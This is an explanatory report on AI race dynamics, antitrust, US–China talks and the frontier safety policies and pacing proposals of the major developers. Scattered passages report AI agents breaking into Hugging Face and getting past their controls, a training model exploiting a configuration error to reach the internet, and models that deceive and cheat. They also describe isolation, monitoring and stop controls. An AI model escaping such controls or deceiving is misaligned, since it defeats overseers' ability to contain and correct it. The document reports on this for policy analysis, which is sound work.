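Once safety is below its maximum, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves it. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2, so capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
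|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The percentages are the risk of disaster, which rises with the number of teams in every row here. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

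More information also raises the risk in this table. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that knows a rival is just behind therefore takes less care than one that knows it is far ahead.

The information in the model is about capability, which developers already reveal through product launches and leaderboards. Outside inspectors can check precautions instead, so the model's result need not count against letting them inspect AI companies. Teams in the model cannot make their own precautions depend on a rival's, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let teams escape the race to the bottom. The model also has a single winner, which exaggerates what a company loses by coming second when several firms can sell similar products.

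### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition pushes companies to cut corners, but thinks it can also push them to be careful. He calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that rivals can adopt them, and its analyses of risk so that the public can oversee the industry better. It also competes for staff by being careful. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

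If careful companies attract better staff and more customers, they lose fewer than the 30 points in the first table by slowing down. At least one practice has already spread between companies. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, recounted that Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost as much access as an employee, and that Altman soon announced OpenAI would do the same. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. To slow development, Amodei also wants companies and governments to coordinate, rather than relying on example alone.

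The strategy works best for a company in the lead, though Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, Amodei adds that a company that is behind can still have some influence on others.

Mowshowitz uses that admission against Amodei, arguing that if Anthropic could raise standards from second or joint first place, it has less of an excuse for pushing the frontier forward. Amodei can reply that Anthropic would have less influence from that position, but the disagreement depends on how much less, and his examples from recruitment don't settle that. Mowshowitz also worries that the recruiting method could mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, and another company would then overestimate how much the practice matters to candidates.

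### What the employees asked for

People inside the AI companies made the race argument themselves in the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked only for US support in developing the tools to slow it, and did not name a safe speed or say what should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised the narrow wording because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether the time to act had come. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

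The statement had more than 1,100 signatures when Metz and Ghaffary reported on it in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, several Anthropic co-founders, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

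Andrew Trask compared the statement's first-day signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced his figures. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. SpaceX was notably absent. Many employees had hardly had time to read the statement, so the low percentages do not show that the rest opposed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. John Schulman, who signed the petition and is the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

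### "Go ahead"

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, Sacks replied to the developers in a post on X (reproduced in Townhall, 2026). "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most capable models and had themselves claimed that their lead was widening. He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and stop pretending they needed permission.

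Sacks thought they also had selfish reasons to do it. A damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge product liability claims, and after the Hugging Face incident customers would pay for models that behaved predictably. He said their request for a regulatory framework would look like blackmail. In an interview the next day, which 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) summarised, he accepted some transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors were truly independent. He did not think METR was independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

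In terms of the payoff table, Sacks is saying that the leaders gain little by racing and already stand to lose a lot if something goes wrong. The developers mainly reply that antitrust law prevents them from coordinating, that they cannot see what their rivals are doing, and that other companies are close behind.

#### Antitrust law

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down by itself, but it becomes an obstacle when competitors agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits and harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including plain agreements to limit output. A joint pause on new models could look like one of those.

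A good motive might not make such an agreement legal. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

He finds that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. There is no agreement to prosecute if each laboratory decides for itself when to pause. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, are easier to defend than a direct pact between laboratories. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

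On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the other chief executives publicly backed Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July petition as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually.

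CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that Amodei had asked the government for what he called a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

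Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collected these remarks, notes that the agencies already allow companies to share technical information about cyberthreats. Companies could probably share reports of dangerous model behaviour on the same basis. Agreeing on when to train or release models is much closer to limiting output, and private plaintiffs could still sue over it whatever the official guidance.

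So Sacks is right that neither company needs a waiver to slow down on its own. But the two companies are competitors, so the agreement he suggests, not to build superintelligence, would raise the antitrust problem. Congress could remove that problem by requiring developers to stop at certain capability levels, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

#### Rivals and followers

Sacks conceded that he did not know what the developers saw in their laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI don't know what is happening in each other's laboratories either. If each fears that the other is secretly racing, both may keep going even if both would prefer to slow down. Having only two leaders makes this problem easier to solve, because inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but someone still has to inspect them and both companies have to trust the result.

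The reply about followers depends on the size of the lead. If a company is six months ahead of a rival that keeps going at the old speed, it can run at half speed for a year before the rival catches up. Sacks cannot easily argue both that the leaders are far ahead and that a modest slowdown would make them lose their position. The developers have a similar problem if they tell investors that their lead is growing and tell the government that they would lose it by slowing down.

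The two leading developers have a stronger argument when they cite competition from each other. They can be well ahead of everyone else while nearly level with each other, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a small gap at the top makes public information dangerous. Even so, a company can slow down alone for a while. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later postponed its next training run. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown by one company than against a delay of a few weeks.

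### China

China makes the argument harder to answer because no American court or agency can make Chinese companies keep a promise. Alberto reported that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks had just told two American companies to slow down, but he warned in a CBS interview that China would race ahead if "we just pause all development", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Sacks's two positions are compatible if he wants the leading companies to slow down a little by choice and opposes a pause for everyone.

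The developers also use China as a reason not to stop. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Anthropic argues that democracies' lead in computing power depends on both their own innovation and these export controls.

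Export controls can allow more time for safety work. In the example above, a six-month lead let the leader work at half speed for a year before the follower caught up. If a shortage of chips held the follower to 80 percent of the old speed, the leader could work at half speed for 20 months. The extra time is only useful to safety if the leader does slow down, since otherwise the controls just give it a bigger lead.

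Chinese companies have adapted to the chip shortage by using better algorithms and engineering to get more out of limited computing power, as Brookings describes, and models like Kimi K3 show how far this can take them. Amodei sees such progress as a reason for stricter controls. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important", as quoted by ChinaTalk. The opposite reading is that controls have encouraged Chinese developers to become efficient, which would make the controls less useful over time. Both readings could be true, since a company may become more efficient and still fall behind because it lacks chips.

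Controls also make an agreement less attractive to China. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping the controls, so China would be agreeing to slow down while it is behind. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei would also gain commercially from the controls, so the suspicion is understandable even if his worry about authoritarian states is sincere.

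President Xi Jinping was more conciliatory when he visited Washington later that month. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi said AI's development must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed.

On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks about risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both steps the following day. The published terms do not limit AI development, but the channel could help in an emergency. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. It could also give the two governments some practice in sharing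 sensitive information, which they would have to do before either could check whether the other had slowed down.

A few days earlier, world leaders had proposed controls on AI, but the United States and China did not join, according to a 22 September headline carried in UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). A pact without those two countries would not directly bind Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot.

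## Company rules that tie safeguards to capability thresholds

The leading developers have each written a policy on when a model is too dangerous to build or release without stronger protection. The policies name abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer tests its models for those abilities. When a model crosses a capability threshold, or comes so close that the developer cannot rule it out, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. Some policies also require the developer to stop if it lacks those safeguards.

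These policies are voluntary, and the companies that wrote them usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Legislators have nevertheless built on them in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve policies. All twelve covered accountability and future updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Without it, a developer can wrongly conclude that a model is harmless because testers prompted it poorly and missed its dangerous abilities.

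### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a higher level for models that crossed certain capability thresholds.

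The first such threshold to matter was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had required since October 2024 an affirmative case that a new model was far enough from each threshold. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to treat the model as potentially dangerous.

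On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not determined that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

Some protections prevent customers from getting dangerous help. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen requests and answers while the main model is still writing. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways round the restrictions, and exempts some trusted users. Other protections make the model's weights harder to steal. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed requiring several people to authorise access to the weights.

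The safeguards were ready when the model was, so the case does not show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model without them. The company had also eased the security requirement eight days earlier, on 14 May. Before then, the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be able to stop any insider except a highly sophisticated one compromised by a state. The new wording extended the exception to any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

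Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, who would probably never see stolen weights unless the thief published them. But Anthropic could have made it much earlier, and it relaxed the rule just before it had to comply.

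### The promise to pause

GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

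Anthropic's reason is the race argument. It adds that a developer that paused while less careful rivals carried on would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and now asks instead for a strong argument that a model is safe.

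The current policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
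- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither duty applies if even one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would be safe. Poor information can also keep the duties from applying, since each depends on evidence about other companies. The policy therefore requires no delay in the kind of race that developers say they are in.

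Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to do so. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps choose the board) must both approve the risk report. It must also publish an analysis of the competition and describe its efforts to get governments to act. These steps would make a decision to continue slower and more visible, but would not prevent it.

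In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and had made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. He credited the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and a model. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake.

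In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations for the industry while it is ahead, voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional policy conditional. The older policy already had an exception, in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. But the commenter is right that the change was large. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it had a special reason to continue without the safeguards, and now it has to stop only if particular facts about its competitors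 hold.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the threshold that triggers those two duties. Under its policy, the threshold is reached if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

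Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this part of its policy repeatedly as its models improved. In March 2025 it had two thresholds, a lower one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower one, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later, and the current policy has no entry-level threshold. Dropping that threshold had a limited practical effect, because the main extra requirement it triggered was a written case about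 the risk of misalignment. Anthropic had already produced one for Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports cover the same material.

In April, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" in its threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, though readers could have taken it to mean doubling how much each researcher gets done. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if the threshold measured researchers' productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it months earlier. The company has a sound but limited defence, because researchers can work faster without the models improving at the same rate.

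A further edit in July excluded cases in which AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have halved without AI tools but holds steady with them, Anthropic does not count that as crossing the threshold.

METR published its own measurement on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In terms of the policy's example, that is roughly a 65-fold gain in a year, with an interval from 27-fold to about 470-fold. The interval is too wide to show whether the pace of progress has doubled, so someone has to make a judgement.

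Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too.

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In the 2 November version, it warned that it might be close to the threshold (Playtech, 2026). On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*,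 both judgements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

Anthropic therefore did not revise the threshold to keep its models below it, and it acted on a forecast without waiting for proof. The consequences were milder than they would have been in 2025, when Anthropic would have needed matching safeguards to continue. It now plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and sabotage. It also plans ambitious security research, which it had begun by April, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider.

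Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at this threshold go further. It says developers should be able to resist hackers backed by leading states and prevent even their own chief executives from bypassing the rules on using the models. Anthropic says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

### OpenAI's two levels and three stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, introduced in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the same standard also applies during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

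OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

These levels apply to the framework's tracked categories, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put less understood dangers into separate research categories, for which it was still developing tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, and bypassing safety mechanisms among them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got past their controls, so a danger that OpenAI had put in a research category became a practical problem within about 15 months.

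In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model is Critical if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI had not formally classified Astra as Critical, but it restricted the model's network access, strengthened the protection of its weights and suspended work that did not meet the stricter security rules. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a sufficient reason to add safeguards.

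OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely written in 2023. Old thresholds can be badly drawn, and a company learns most about them when a model gets close, which is also when it has the strongest commercial reason to loosen them.

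OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, instead divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's aims, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees or customers use a model, alignment and controls built into the surrounding system matter more.

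OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The isolation has failed once since the Hugging Face incident. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

Reviews at every stage also cover models that OpenAI does not plan to release, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI still judges for itself whether the combined protections are "sufficient". The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Neither body is independent of OpenAI in the way a regulator would be.

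### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before broad deployment. The April 2026 version merged the risks of misalignment and automated AI research.

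The same update added tracked capability levels alongside the critical levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomed the tracked levels and a stronger security standard. It called the new governance section thin and objected that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Meta defines its thresholds by uplift, or how much a model would help someone carry out a specific catastrophic plan. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. The corresponding sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) keeps the reference to the table but drops the promise to stop. The table could still require a halt, so the deletion alone does not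 prove that Meta has allowed itself to continue. But it makes the commitment less prominent, in a document that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented as significantly more rigorous.

xAI's August 2025 policy covered malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). It described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which left xAI free not to use them. In June 2026, xAI reorganised its approach around the behaviour of individual models (xAI, 2026). The company now assesses how easily people can abuse a model, whether the model has worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and whether it has abilities with both good and bad uses, such as hacking.

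| Company and policy date | Example of what it looks for | What follows | Must it stop if safeguards are lacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress doubles because of automated research | More monitoring, security research and outside review | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Yes, though it may adjust its requirements if a rival lacks safeguards |
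| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A critical capability level | Mitigations and an internally approved safety case | Broad deployment has to wait for approval |
| Meta, April 2026 | Substantial help with a catastrophic plan | Measures listed for each risk level | The explicit promise in the 2025 text is gone from the matching sentence |
| xAI, June 2026 | Abuse, deception or offensive hacking | Evaluation and mitigation of each behaviour | METR found no halting condition in an earlier version |

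### How much the exceptions weaken the rules

OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match the least careful company, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

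The argument for such exceptions is much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, one company's filters prevent little harm. But a company's own misaligned model is an additional source of danger. If a rival's model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a second company deploys a model with the same independent risk, the combined chance rises to 19 percent. Anthropic's two conditional duties nonetheless cover both kinds of risk.

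Outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken a promise that relies on words such as "adequate", "sufficiently" or "strong argument". Precise rules are easier to check. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic could report that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

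Anthropic then relaxed several of the rules. It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and it replaced a required sixfold safety margin before a threshold with an informal estimate. Anthropic explained that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also made the policy harder to break.

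Some revisions made the rules stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Outside review is probably the best remedy for vague standards, since a reviewer can publicly dispute what counts as strong. But unless the trust requests one, the policy guarantees a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

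### Grades for the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management, including practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic's score is for the version that still contained the promise to pause.

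AI developers, unlike nuclear engineers, lack decades of accident data and a stable technology. This may excuse a company for not knowing the probability of a disaster, but it is a weaker excuse for not writing down how much risk the company would accept.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* uses a panel of reviewers to grade companies in six domains, including governance and technical research as well as safety frameworks. Anthropic came first overall and led five domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute has campaigned for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, so its safety standard is demanding, but that does not explain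 the large gaps between companies.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice from any of the twelve policies on every criterion. Anthropic could thus have gained 20 points by copying its competitors, but the remaining 46 needed for a full score would have required commitments that no company had yet put in writing.

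## Proposals to slow the growth of capabilities

A developer can follow its own safety policy exactly and still build more capable models as quickly as it likes, as long as its safeguards keep up. Pacing would limit how quickly it builds them. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and on 30 November he and OpenAI each published a plan.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes as someone who wants advanced AI soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still asks companies to slow down. They would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

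His two reasons, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack, are connected. He argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, which leaves less time to fix misalignment like that of the attacking agents before such agents become capable of causing a catastrophe. Estimates of how much time remains are guesses. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*.

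Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company does what Anthropic has already promised and admits embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

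The first step does not slow the growth of capabilities by itself, but without it nobody could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. The steps do not have to happen in this order.

Amodei judges any slowdown by what researchers would do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

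This argument applies better to laboratory research than to the other uses of a pause. Researchers need a model capable of deception to study how it deceives, but governments can train inspectors and work out how to monitor computing centres without a dangerous model. In July 2026, employees of the AI companies complained that the tools for slowing frontier development still did not exist. Three years of preparation could have helped to create them, even if training had continued.

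### A waiting period between generations

The November essay lists five principles for a federal law. The first three cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and the last two deal with speed.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, without causing concern. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any person understanding the process. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt it. He proposes to separate the two with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Developers could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

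Suppose each generation takes 60 days to build, and work on it cannot begin until the previous model is available. About 6 generations (365 ÷ 60) then fit in a year. Adding a wait of w days to each generation reduces that to 365 ÷ (60 + w). The table also shows results for build times of 20 and 180 days.

| Days to build a generation | Generations a year, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
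|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

A fixed wait has little effect while each generation takes half a year, but a large effect once automation has shortened that to weeks. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked, and a 14-day wait would limit it to at most 26. Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control, fits this pattern well.

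The calculation exaggerates the effect, because a company would not stop work while it waited. In several situations the rule would hardly bind at all:

- Researchers can carry on with the previous model if it is nearly as good as the new one.
- Another step may take longer anyway. If a company's chips are busy for the next four months, it loses little by waiting 90 days to plan the next training run with its newest model.
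- A company could improve its models in many small steps, none of which counts as a significant increase in capability.
- Anthropic applies its own 14-day trial only to models that advance the frontier. If a law copied that condition, a company that merely caught up with the leader would not have to wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one being held back.

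Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reached similar figures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he considers generous, and he stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. His figures and the earlier ones come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

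On these figures, the initial wait would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. It may require more, because the delay per day was higher for the 14-day wait, at 2.6 days, and so seems to shrink as waits get longer. The agency could close some of the gap by using its power to extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time.

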